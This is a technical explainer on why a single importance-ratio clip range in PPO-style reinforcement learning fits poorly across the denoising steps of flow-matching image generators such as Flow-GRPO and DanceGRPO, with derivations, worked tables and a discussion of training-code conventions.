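# Why importance-ratio clipping fails across denoising steps when flow models are trained by reinforcement learning

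## How are flow models trained by reinforcement learning, and what is clipping for?

Importance-ratio clipping is a safeguard in reinforcement learning, where a model generates samples, receives a score for each, and changes its weights to make high-scoring samples more likely. Clipping stops a sample from driving that change further once the model has moved a set distance from the version that generated the sample. OpenAI researchers introduced the rule in 2017 as part of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a later variant for large language models, kept it. Since 2025, researchers have also used GRPO to fine-tune image generators built on flow matching, which produce an image over a series of denoising steps. The importance ratio behaves differently from one step to the next, so a single clipping limit does not suit them all.

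### Flow matching

Flow matching is a method for training a neural network to turn random noise into data. Take a real image x₀ and an array of Gaussian noise x₁ of the same size, and blend them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 1 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the finished image. As t grows, the blend moves along a straight line at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives the blend, t and a text prompt, and training minimizes the squared error between its output and that velocity. As Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) explain in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, this is ordinary regression and doesn't require running the generator during training. Many pairs of image and noise can produce the same blend, so the network learns the average velocity over all of them. The learned function v_θ(x_t, t) is called a velocity field because it assigns a velocity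 to every point at every time.

To generate a sample, the sampler follows the line backwards. It starts from fresh noise at t = 1, then repeatedly evaluates the network and moves the array a short distance against the predicted velocity until it reaches t = 0. Each move is a denoising step, and steps are called high-noise early in the process and low-noise late in it. Large image models do this on latents, which are compressed arrays that a separate decoder turns into pixels.

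Most experiments on clipping use one of two text-to-image flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) from Stability AI or FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs. Both are better at making attractive pictures than at following detailed instructions. Reinforcement learning has attracted interest because it can greatly improve instruction following. One common test is GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the counts, colours and positions of objects. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to raise SD3.5-M's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at writing requested text into an image from 59% to 92%.

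### Adding noise to the sampler

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model regarded as a source of random choices. Training compares several choices made in the same situation and shifts probability towards the better ones. There is little to compare in a flow model, because the starting noise determines everything that follows. Liu and colleagues also point out that the update rule needs the probability of each step under the model, which takes a lot of computation to find with a deterministic sampler.

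Two teams published the same solution in May 2025. Liu and colleagues called theirs Flow-GRPO; Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, covered video as well as images. Both replace the deterministic equation with a stochastic one that injects fresh noise at every step. Written for a step of length dt, from time t to the slightly earlier time t − dt, the new sampler is

x_next = μ_θ(x_t, t) + s·z

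μ_θ(x_t, t) = x_t − [v_θ + (σ_t² / 2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ)]·dt

s = σ_t·√dt

where z is a new draw of standard Gaussian noise and σ_t sets how much randomness the sampler adds.

In the formula for the mean, the term x_t − v_θ·dt is the old deterministic step. Substituting the definition of the blend shows that x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ is the network's estimate of x₁, the pure noise in the blend. The new step therefore removes somewhat more noise than the old one, then adds fresh noise. To first order in dt, the extra noise removed and the fresh noise added balance, and Liu and colleagues prove that in continuous time the latents at each t have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler.

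With few steps, the stochastic sampler matches the deterministic one only approximately. Images from 40 stochastic steps look the same as images from the deterministic sampler, but images from ten steps show colour drift and blurred detail. Liu and colleagues still train on ten steps and use 40 for finished images. They argue that GRPO uses only the ranking of images against each other, and that poor images can still be ranked. Cutting the steps from 40 to ten sped up training more than fourfold without lowering the final reward.

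Each denoising step now draws x_next from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_θ and standard deviation s, the step noise. Its log probability density is −|x_next − μ_θ|² / (2s²) plus a constant. Only the mean depends on the network's weights. The schedule for σ_t sets the step noise, so it is the same for any two versions of the network.

The two methods differ in that schedule, as Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, a proposed repair of the clipping rule, set out side by side:

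- Flow-GRPO uses σ_t = η·√(t / (1 − t)), with η = 0.7.
- DanceGRPO uses a constant, σ_t = η, with η = 0.3.

On a grid of ten equal steps, the step noise under the Flow-GRPO schedule falls ninefold, from about 0.66 at t = 0.9 to 0.22 at t = 0.5 and 0.07 at t = 0.1. Under the constant schedule, it stays at about 0.09. If the sampler spaces its steps unevenly, √dt also varies, so the step noise changes even when σ_t is constant.

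Both teams chose η by trial and error. Liu and colleagues found that reward rose more slowly at η = 0.1, that raising η from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no improvement, and that much larger values ruined the images and, as a result, the reward. Xue and colleagues report that values below 0.3 hurt performance and that higher values sometimes made the trained model produce noisy images.

### Advantage and importance ratio

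For each prompt the model generates a group of images, 24 in Flow-GRPO and 12 in DanceGRPO, and a reward function scores every finished image. The advantage of image i is its reward relative to its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the average reward to expect from a given situation. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network. Xue and colleagues also start every image in a group from the same initial noise, so the images differ only because of the noise added during the steps. When they used different starting noise within a group, video training became unstable and the model learned to exploit the reward.

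The reward comes only at the end, but every step needs a training signal. Both methods apply an image's advantage unchanged to all of its denoising steps, including any that made the image worse. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the resulting credit-assignment problem severe.

The importance ratio connects the advantage to the weights. For one sampled step,

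r = p_θ(x_next | x_t, prompt) / p_old(x_next | x_t, prompt)

where p_old is the density under the model that generated the sample and p_θ the density under the model as it now stands. A ratio of 1.1 means that the updated model would take this step with 10% higher density than before. Since both densities are Gaussians of width s, the ratio depends on how far the mean has moved compared with s, and so on the denoising step.

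The simplest objective is the average of r·A. Maximizing this average raises the ratio for steps from good images and lowers it for steps from bad ones, but the objective doesn't limit how far the ratio moves.

### Trust regions and the clipped objective

Generating samples takes a lot of computation, so using each batch for several weight updates saves work. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that doing this with the plain objective often produces destructively large changes to the policy. The samples come from the old policy, so they become a poorer guide as the new policy moves away from it.

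A trust region is the neighbourhood of the old policy within which its samples still count as reliable. Measuring the neighbourhood requires a distance between policies, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over samples from one distribution, of the logarithm of its density divided by the other's. It is zero when the two distributions agree. For two Gaussians of equal width s it reduces to

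KL = |d|² / (2s²)

where d, the mean displacement, is the difference between the two means. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, maximizes the average of r·A on condition that the average KL divergence from the old policy stays below a fixed bound. That works, but it takes a more complicated optimizer than ordinary gradient ascent.

PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead. For each sample it uses

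min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function returns r when r lies inside the band and the nearer edge of the band when it does not. The number ε is the clip range; Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2. Inside the band the two terms are equal and the sample contributes its full gradient. Outside it there are four cases, shown here for ε = 0.2 and advantages of plus and minus 1.

| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the objective | Gradient |
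|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7 | kept |
| −1 | 0.7 | min(−0.7, −0.8) = −0.8 | zero |
| −1 | 1.3 | min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3 | kept |

Clipping flattens the objective, and so removes the gradient, once a good sample's ratio rises above 1.2 or a bad sample's ratio falls below 0.8. If a good sample's ratio instead falls below 0.8, or a bad sample's rises above 1.2, the model has moved the wrong way, and PPO keeps the gradient so that later updates can correct the mistake. The two limits restrain updates evenly in both directions as long as the ratios are spread evenly around 1.

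Clipping stops a sample's own gradient from pushing its ratio further outside the band, but all samples share the same weights, so gradients from other samples can still carry the ratio well past the edge. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region.

The original evidence for the approximation was experimental. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks and rescaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. The average was not very sensitive to ε, at 0.76 for ε = 0.1 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units,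 and the result does not guarantee that one value of ε would suit every step of an image generator.

### How many updates share a batch

Right after sampling, the current model and the old model are the same, so every ratio is 1 and the first update never triggers the clip. Clipping can matter only from the second update on the same batch.

This mattered little for PPO. In the Atari experiments, Schulman and colleagues collected batches of 1,024 timesteps from eight copies of the game and went through each batch three times in groups of 256, for a total of 12 updates. Flow models get far fewer updates per batch. Xue and colleagues list four for each batch of 384 images (32 prompts with 12 images each). For Flow-GRPO, the number has to be inferred from the instructions that accompany the code. A copy on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recommends accumulating gradients over half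 of the sampled batches before changing the weights. That implies two updates per round of sampling, and the clip can act on only the second.

Whether clipping affects an image also depends on how the trainer divides the batch. The documentation of verl-omni, a training library with a Flow-GRPO implementation, describes splitting the sampled images into mini-batches, one for each update. The first update changes the model, so the ratios of images in the second mini-batch have already moved away from 1 when those images are first used. Images in the first mini-batch are used while their ratios are still 1, so clipping doesn't affect them unless the trainer makes another pass over the data. With two mini-batches and a single pass, clipping has no effect on half of the images.

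In one configuration of DanceGRPO, clipping has no effect. Some models need classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Xue and colleagues found training with guidance unstable, so they reduced the updates per batch to one, which helped. With one update, the ratio is always 1, so the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. FLUX.1-dev does not need guidance during training, so this does not affect its runs.

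The clip range is very small. Xue and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, and Wang and colleagues used the same value for their Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO baselines. The original PPO experiments used 0.2, a range 2,000 times wider. Such a narrow range makes sense only if the ratios hardly move, and Wang and colleagues report that they typically stay within 0.001 of 1. A shift of a few ten-thousandths in the ratio, which would be negligible in a robotics experiment, therefore determines whether a sample keeps its gradient.

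### Over-optimization

Training maximizes a reward that only approximates what people want from an image, so the reward's value is called the proxy score. To check whether the images really improve, researchers compute a gold score from other quality measures that training does not use. Over-optimization, or reward hacking, is the phase in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

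Xue and colleagues, for example, trained FLUX.1-dev with HPS-v2.1, a model that predicts human aesthetic preference, as the reward. The HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, fell from 0.405 to 0.376, and GenEval accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.561. The images also began to look unnatural and oily. Adding the CLIP score to the reward reversed both declines, but the HPS-v2.1 score then rose less.

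These "gold" measures are imperfect. Wang and colleagues combine three automatic scorers (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward). PickScore, another learned model of human preference, is the proxy in one of their tasks and a gold measure during training in the other two. Such scorers can share blind spots. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without further restraint, their image-quality measures did not fall, but different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures.

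Their remedy was a KL penalty, which is different from the trust region. The penalty measures distance from the original pretrained model throughout training, while PPO's clip measures distance from the model that generated the current batch. Because that reference model changes with every batch, even a clip that perfectly limited the change in each round would allow a large drift over hundreds of rounds.

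SD3.5-M reached 95% accuracy on the GenEval task with or without the penalty, but its score from DeQA, a model that rates visible distortion, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Liu and colleagues' claim of very little reward hacking rests on the runs with the penalty, which also took longer to reach the same reward. Xue and colleagues saw little difference in their experiments and left the penalty out by default. Wang and colleagues also left it out, both for their baselines and for their own method, so clipping was the only part of the objective that limited the updates in those runs.

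## Why does the importance ratio behave differently at each denoising step?

The distribution of the importance ratio varies too much across a flow model's denoising steps for one clip range to suit them all. A short calculation with two Gaussians shows why it varies.

### The log-ratio of one step

The calculation is easier with the logarithm of the ratio, because division becomes subtraction. Both models' densities are Gaussians of width s, so the constants in front of them cancel, which leaves

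log r = ( |x_next − μ_old|² − |x_next − μ_θ|² ) / (2s²)

The old model generated the sample, so x_next = μ_old + s·z, where z is the noise that the sampler drew. With d = μ_θ − μ_old for the mean displacement, the first difference is s·z and the second is s·z − d:

log r = ( |s·z|² − |s·z − d|² ) / (2s²)

Expanding the second square gives |s·z|² − 2s(z·d) + |d|². The |s·z|² terms cancel:

log r = ( 2s(z·d) − |d|² ) / (2s²)

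log r = (z·d)/s − |d|²/(2s²)

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang and colleagues) derives this formula. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) and *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two later papers that propose other repairs, reach the same result. The *GRPO-Guard* version has a minus sign in front of the noise term because it defines the displacement as old minus new. The sign doesn't change the distribution, since Gaussian noise is symmetric.

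The first term is positive when the random noise pointed in the direction the model's mean later moved, and negative when it pointed the other way. The second term does not depend on the noise and is never positive.

For a given current latent, d is a fixed vector, so z·d is normal with mean zero and variance |d|². Dividing by s and subtracting the second term gives a log-ratio that is normal with

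mean = −λ/2 and variance = λ, where λ = |d|² / s²

Wang, Priye and colleagues call λ the path variance. It is the squared distance between the two models' means at a given step, measured in units of the step noise, and it equals twice the KL divergence between the models at that step. λ determines both the mean and variance of the log-ratio. Any density ratio averages exactly 1 over samples from the old model, so a normal log-ratio with variance λ must have mean −λ/2.

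Suppose an update moves the mean by the same distance, |d| = 0.01, at three steps of an evenly spaced ten-step grid under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. The step noise falls ninefold from t = 0.9 to t = 0.1, so the standard deviation of the log-ratio rises ninefold. It works out to 0.015 at t = 0.9, 0.045 at t = 0.5 and 0.136 at t = 0.1, while the log-ratio's centre moves from −0.0001 to −0.001 and −0.009. With PPO's original clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, practically no samples would fall outside at t = 0.9, about one in 40,000 would at t = 0.5, and about 14% would at t = 0.1.

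The spread is much larger than the shift when λ is small. The standard deviation is √λ and the shift is λ/2, so at λ = 0.0001 the first is 200 times the second. Ping and colleagues describe the noise as being of the same order as the signal. That holds for their worked example, where λ is 1, the centre is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, but it understates the noise when updates are small. (Common training code averages the log-ratio over the latent's coordinates instead of summing it, which changes the balance between shift and spread.)

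The log-ratio is normally distributed for a single latent, but a batch contains many latents and prompts, each with its own λ. Wang, Priye and colleagues show that the pooled log-ratio at a step has mean −½ times the average λ, and variance equal to the average λ plus a quarter of the variance of λ. The second variance term matters only if λ is large or differs greatly between latents. The result also depends on both models using the same step noise. If the network predicted its own noise level, the constants would no longer cancel.

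### From mean displacement to velocity change

To compare steps, it helps to write λ in terms of Δv, the difference between the updated model's velocity and the old model's at the same latent. In the formula for the sampler's mean, everything that does not contain the velocity cancels:

d = −(1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t))·dt·Δv

Squaring this and dividing by s² = σ_t²·dt gives

λ = dt·( 1/σ_t + σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) )²·|Δv|²

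The KL divergence is half of this expression, and Liu and colleagues use this form to penalize distance from the pretrained model.

The noise level σ_t appears in both terms in the bracket. More noise lowers λ through the term 1/σ_t, because the same change in velocity is harder to detect among larger random moves. But it raises λ through the other term, because a noisier sampler has to remove more of the old noise at each step. The sampler uses the velocity to estimate that noise, so a change in velocity moves the mean further.

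Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, σ_t = η·√(t/(1 − t)), both terms contain the factor √((1 − t)/t), and the formula simplifies to

λ = dt·((1 − t)/t)·(η/2 + 1/η)²·|Δv|²

Several of the papers use the symbol a for η. The factor containing η is 3.16 at η = 0.7, and its minimum is 2, at η ≈ 1.41. This factor is the same at every step, so changing η scales λ equally at all steps and cannot make them more alike. The factor (1 − t)/t makes λ differ between steps. It is 1/9 at t = 0.9 and 9 at t = 0.1, so for equal velocity changes and step lengths, λ is 81 times larger at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9.

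DanceGRPO's constant noise level gives a much flatter pattern. The table compares the two schedules for a velocity change of size 1 and dt = 0.1. The values are calculated from the formula for λ, not measured.

| t | λ, Flow-GRPO schedule (η = 0.7) | λ, constant noise (η = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.035 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 2.19 |

With constant noise, λ rises by a factor of about 2 from t = 0.9 to t = 0.1. The two schedules are close at t = 0.1 but differ by a factor of 32 at t = 0.9. Most of Flow-GRPO's imbalance therefore comes from the early steps, where the sampler adds so much noise that a change in the network hardly affects the ratio.

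A third sampler, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS), sets the step noise in proportion to the time at which the step ends. Ping and colleagues use it alongside Flow-GRPO's sampler and give the corresponding formula for the KL divergence. By that formula, for equal velocity changes, λ is 64 times larger for the step from t = 0.2 to 0.1 than for the step from 0.9 to 0.8, whatever the noise setting. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, it is 36 times larger. The last CPS step ends at t = 0, so it has no noise and no importance ratio can be computed for it.

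### Uneven steps

So far dt has been equal for all steps. Many samplers for large image models instead use a timestep shift, which makes the steps smaller at the noisy end and larger near the finished image. The following table assumes, as an example, ten steps and a shift of 3, meaning t = 3u/(1 + 2u) with u falling evenly from 1 to 0. The other columns are calculated for a velocity change of size 1.

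| Step | t at start | dt | Step noise s, Flow-GRPO | λ, Flow-GRPO | λ, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.036 | – | – | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.041 | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.923 | 0.048 | 0.53 | 0.013 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.057 | 0.44 | 0.026 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.068 | 0.39 | 0.048 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.35 | 0.088 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.667 | 0.104 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.21 |
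| 8 | 0.563 | 0.134 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 0.429 | 0.179 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 3.58 |

The first step has no Flow-GRPO values because the schedule's formula gives an infinite noise level at t = 1, so a trainer has to substitute a finite one.

On this grid, λ rises about 490-fold from the second step to the last, even though t never falls below 0.25. The difference on an even grid is 81-fold. The step noise falls less than fourfold, which accounts for a factor of about 13 in λ. The rest comes from step length, because the last step is six times as long as the second. The same change in velocity therefore moves the mean six times as far, and λ depends on the square of that distance.

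The standard deviation of the log-ratio grows with the square root of λ, so it is about 22 times larger at the last step than at the second. A clip range equal to one standard deviation at the last step would equal about 22 standard deviations at the second, where clipping would never take effect. If the range were instead set to one standard deviation at the second step, it would be so narrow at the last step that almost every sample would fall outside it.

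Constant noise does not remove the problem when the grid is uneven. In the last column, λ still rises almost eightfold from the second step to the last, mostly because the steps get longer.

### The velocity change is not constant

These comparisons assume that the velocity change is the same at every step. In training it can vary, because although the network uses the same weights at every t, an update can alter its output more at some values of t than at others. The velocity change would have to be 22 times smaller at the last step than at the second to cancel the 490-fold difference on the shifted grid.

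The difference in λ between steps also depends on which quantity we assume an update changes equally. At any point in sampling, the network's velocity implies a prediction of the finished image, x_t − t·v_θ, so a velocity change of a given size alters the predicted image nine times as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1. Assuming equal velocity changes seems a reasonable starting point, since most of the picture is still undecided early in sampling and only details remain near the end. If an update instead altered the predicted image equally at both times, the velocity change would be nine times larger at t = 0.1, and the 81-fold difference in λ would become 6,561-fold. The formula gives the sensitivity of each step exactly, but finding out how large λ becomes requires measurements from a training run.

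### Plus or minus η²/2

The papers differ on one sign in the factor that converts a velocity change into a change in the mean. For Flow-GRPO's schedule, Wang and colleagues give this factor as 1 + η²/2, and the formulas of Ping and colleagues imply the same, but the appendix of *λ-Controlled GRPO* gives 1 − η²/2.

The difference comes from the direction of time. Injected noise spreads the latents out, so a sampler that preserves their distribution has to compensate by pulling them towards more probable regions. The pull is the same whichever way the process runs, but the velocity is not. The velocity v_θ points from image to noise. A process that runs towards noise moves along v_θ, and the correction partly opposes it:

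move = [ v_θ − (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ) ]·dt

A process that runs towards the image moves against v_θ, and the correction adds to that movement:

move = −[ v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ) ]·dt

Collecting the terms that contain v_θ gives 1 − η²/2 in the first case and 1 + η²/2 in the second. Squaring the displacement in λ removes the overall minus sign but doesn't change the sign before η²/2. Wang, Priye and colleagues define their grid from t = 0 up to t = 1, which fits the minus sign. Flow-GRPO generates images from t = 1 down to t = 0, so the plus sign is correct for its sampler.

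Under Flow-GRPO's schedule with η = 0.7, the minus sign makes λ 2.7 times too small at every step, so it does not affect comparisons between steps. It would distort them under constant noise. With η = 0.3, for example, λ at t = 0.1 is about twice its value at t = 0.9, but the minus sign would make it appear to be about a third of that value. The mistake does not affect the main experiments in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, which compute λ directly from the two means instead of from velocities. According to the appendix, the velocity formula works only with the time convention and equation that the sampler uses.

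### The low-noise end

Flow-GRPO's step noise shrinks towards zero as t does, which raises the question of whether λ can become infinite. Wang, Priye and colleagues give a condition in terms of the drift, the quantity in square brackets that the sampler multiplies by dt. Let Δ(t) be the average squared difference between the two models' drifts. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule,

average λ = Δ(t)·(1 − t)·dt / (η²·t)

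As t approaches 0, λ grows without limit if Δ(t) stays above some positive value, but remains finite if Δ(t) shrinks at least in proportion to t. More generally, λ stays finite only if the squared change in drift shrinks at least as fast as σ_t².

The condition treats dt as fixed, but a sampler moving from time t towards t = 0 cannot take a step longer than t. The product dt·(1 − t)/t is therefore at most 1 − t, and under Flow-GRPO's schedule with η = 0.7, λ is at most 3.16·|Δv|². This means λ can be large at the last step, but it does not diverge as long as the velocity change stays bounded. It does diverge on a grid that runs upwards from t = 0, because the first step starts where the schedule adds no noise.

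Finer grids do raise the sum of λ over all steps. For evenly spaced steps and a velocity change of size 1, the sum is about 6 with ten steps, 10 with 40 and 20 with 1,000. With constant noise, λ at the final step does diverge as the grid gets finer, because σ_t stays the same but the correction term in the drift contains 1/t. For the same spacing and velocity change, λ at that step is 2.2 with ten steps, 2.1 with 40 and 23 with 1,000, so the effect hardly matters on the coarse grids used in training.

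### What training runs show

Wang and colleagues plotted the importance ratios at each denoising step of a Flow-GRPO run. The distribution shifted left and widened as the noise level fell. Ratios often crossed the clipping threshold at low-noise steps but rarely at high-noise steps. This pattern matches the formula and suggests that the velocity change does not shrink fast enough in training to cancel the effect of the noise schedule.

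Wang, Priye and colleagues checked the predicted centre numerically. They trained a tiny debugging version of Stable Diffusion 3 to produce images that compress well, using eight denoising steps and three random seeds. At the last step, the displacement of the means gave a path variance of 0.0054 per coordinate, which predicts an average log-ratio of −0.0027, the same as the recorded average. This agreement confirms that the code follows the derivation, but it is weak evidence for anything else, because the trainer computes the log-ratio from the same two means and the noise term averages out.

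A more independent observation comes from *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which stores high-reward samples and reuses them in later training rounds to save computation. The models that generated these samples can be many updates old, so the mean displacement is much larger than in ordinary training. When the trainer compared the current model directly with the one that had generated a stored sample, clipping removed more than 40% of the reused samples. Clipping removed only 11.8% when Zhang and colleagues kept the usual ratio, measured from the start of the current round, and corrected for the sample's age with a separate weight.

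They also plotted log-probabilities by denoising step. For reused samples, the values were fairly stable over most of the process and then dropped sharply in the last few steps. The Gaussian formula predicts this kind of drop. Under the current model, a sample from an older model has a log-density that is on average λ/2 lower than that of a fresh sample at the same step, so the gap should widen most quickly where λ grows fastest.

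The match is only qualitative, because Zhang and colleagues plotted log-probabilities rather than ratios and used much older samples than a normal Flow-GRPO batch contains. Their additional explanation is that when the step noise is close to zero, the squared term in the log-density becomes very sensitive to rounding and to the approximation made by taking finite steps. Numerical error could therefore account for part of the cliff.

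Their remedy is also consistent with λ being concentrated in the late steps. The trainer reuses a stored sample only up to a chosen denoising step and generates the rest with the current model. Without this truncation, training became unstable. The weight that corrects for a sample's age is a product of ratios over all steps, so its logarithm is a sum dominated by the steps with the largest λ. On the shifted ten-step grid, with equal velocity changes, the last step supplies about 62% of the total λ and the last two together supply 82%. Regenerating only those two steps would remove most of the variation in the weight.

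## Why do updates from good samples escape the clip?

Clipping removes a good sample's gradient only when its importance ratio is above 1 + ε. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues report that the ratios in flow models average less than 1, so good samples rarely exceed that limit and usually keep their full gradients. Bad samples lose their gradients when their ratios fall below 1 − ε, which the low average makes more likely. Wang and colleagues consider this low average, together with the ratios' unequal spread across denoising steps, the root cause of over-optimization in Flow-GRPO.

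The training code averages over the coordinates of the latent, although the definition of the likelihood ratio calls for a sum. As a result, the mean of the computed ratio can fall below 1, which is impossible for a true likelihood ratio. Averaging also makes the clip range much wider than it looks.

### Mean and median

The mean of the ratio over samples from the old model is

∫ p_old(x)·[ p_θ(x) / p_old(x) ] dx = ∫ p_θ(x) dx = 1

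The old density cancels, and the new density integrates to 1. This holds for two Gaussians however far apart they are.

The mean log-ratio is negative whenever the old and new models differ, because it equals minus the KL divergence between them. For example, suppose the old model chooses between two options with probability 0.5 each, and the new model chooses between them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1, but their logarithms are 0.182 and −0.223, which average −0.020.

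Wang, Priye and colleagues show that the full ratio of a denoising step has mean 1 and median exp(−λ/2). The typical ratio is therefore below 1, but a few very large ratios keep the mean at 1. The median is 0.995 at λ = 0.01, 0.61 at λ = 1 and 0.011 at λ = 9, while the share of samples with ratios below 1 rises from 52% to 69% to 93%. Wang and colleagues correctly calculate the mean log-ratio as −λ/2 but wrongly conclude from it that the expected ratio is below 1.

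A batch may not contain any of those large ratios. At λ = 9, half of the expected value comes from samples with log-ratios above 4.5, which is three standard deviations above the centre. Only about one sample in 740 has a log-ratio that high, so a batch of a few hundred images will often have an average well below 1. When λ is large, the measured average can therefore be low even when the expected value is 1.

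The mean log-ratio is negative for language models as well as image generators. The example with two options has a negative mean, and its probabilities are discrete, like a language model's token probabilities. Wang and colleagues also trace the shift to the quadratic term that Gaussian densities produce in an image generator's log-ratio, but the Gaussian form determines only the size of the shift.

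### Averaging over the latent

A latent is an array of D numbers, and the sampler adds independent noise to each. The density of the whole array is the product of D one-dimensional densities, so its logarithm is a sum of D terms. Common training code takes the mean of these terms instead. That divides the log-ratio by D, and exponentiating the result gives

r^(1/D)

which is the geometric mean of the D coordinates' ratios.

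A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean. In the example with two options, the ratios 1.2 and 0.8 have an ordinary mean of 1 and a geometric mean of 0.98. If the models made this choice D times independently, the product of the ratios would still have an expected value of 1, but its D-th root would settle near 0.98 as D grew.

For a denoising step, the mean-reduced log-ratio is normal with

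centre = −λ/(2D) and standard deviation = √λ/D

Both are D times smaller than for the full log-ratio, so the shift is √λ/2 standard deviations in either case. The variance, however, is D² times smaller. A lognormal variable has mean 1 only if the variance of its logarithm is twice the distance of the centre below zero, and averaging breaks that relation. Wang, Priye and colleagues give the mean of the reduced ratio as

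exp( −λ/(2D) + λ/(2D²) )

The mean ratio is below 1 whenever D is greater than 1 and the models differ. *GRPO-Guard*'s observation is therefore right for the ratio that the code uses, although the derivation does not establish it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the derivation with a one-dimensional Gaussian, "without loss of generality". With one coordinate, the average and the sum are the same and the mean ratio is exactly 1, so the illustration leaves out the effect of averaging over coordinates, which lowers the mean.

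The shift, measured in standard deviations, grows with the size of the latent, because the random terms largely cancel across coordinates while the quadratic terms are all negative and add up. If an update moves the mean of every coordinate by a fraction a of the step noise, then λ = D·a² and the shift is a·√D/2 standard deviations. For images of 512 by 512 pixels, SD3.5-M uses latents with 16 channels on a 64-by-64 grid, so D = 65,536 and √D/2 = 128. Moving each coordinate's mean by 1% of the step noise therefore puts the centre of the log-ratio distribution 1.28 standard deviations below zero.

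### Where the convention comes from

The published formulas use the full density, so the averaging is visible only in code. Liu and colleagues released their code with the Flow-GRPO paper. Bytedance (2026) adapted its sampling file for the verl-omni library and names the original in a comment. For the Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and CPS samplers, the adapted code computes a log-density for every coordinate, then averages them over all dimensions except the batch.

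The averaging convention is older than Flow-GRPO. Black (2023) uses the same line, with the same comment above it, in *modeling_sd_base.py*, part of an implementation of Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), an earlier reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. Liu and colleagues state in the instructions for the Flow-GRPO code that they built it on Black's DDPO code, so the line appears both in code related to Flow-GRPO's starting point and in code derived from Flow-GRPO. Wang, Priye and colleagues also describe averaging as the practice in Flow-GRPO implementations.

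Averaging prevents a few samples with very large weights from dominating an update. At λ = 9, the full ratio is typically about 0.01 but occasionally reaches 90 or more, while the averaged ratio stays very close to 1. But the averaged ratio no longer reweights old samples so that they can stand in for samples from the updated model, which is the purpose of an importance ratio. Because every weight is nearly 1, the ratio serves mainly to trigger the clip.

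Bytedance's code for the CPS sampler departs further from the definition by using the negative squared distance between the sample and the mean as the log-probability, without dividing by 2s². This multiplies the log-ratio by 2s², so the same clip range allows much more movement at low-noise steps. With a step noise of 0.1, the range is effectively 50 times wider than with the division. The shift, measured in standard deviations, is still √λ/2. Leaving out the division also prevents a division by zero at the last CPS step, which has no noise.

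### The tiny-SD3 audit

Wang, Priye and colleagues recorded the spread of the log-ratio as well as its centre in their test on the tiny version of Stable Diffusion 3. They trained on each round's 32 images five times, in batches of eight. The figures below are averages for the last denoising step over the final 50 updates.

The centre term, λ/D, was 0.005425, and the variance term, λ/D², was 3.31 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing the first by the second gives D ≈ 16,390, which agrees within rounding with 16,384, the size of a latent with 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid. The path variance λ of the whole latent was therefore about 89. The table uses these two terms to compare the averaged ratio with the full ratio at that value.

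| Quantity | Averaged ratio | Full ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the log-ratio | −0.0027 | −44 |
| Standard deviation of the log-ratio | 0.00058 | 9.4 |
| Median ratio | 0.9973 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Mean ratio | 0.9973 | 1 |

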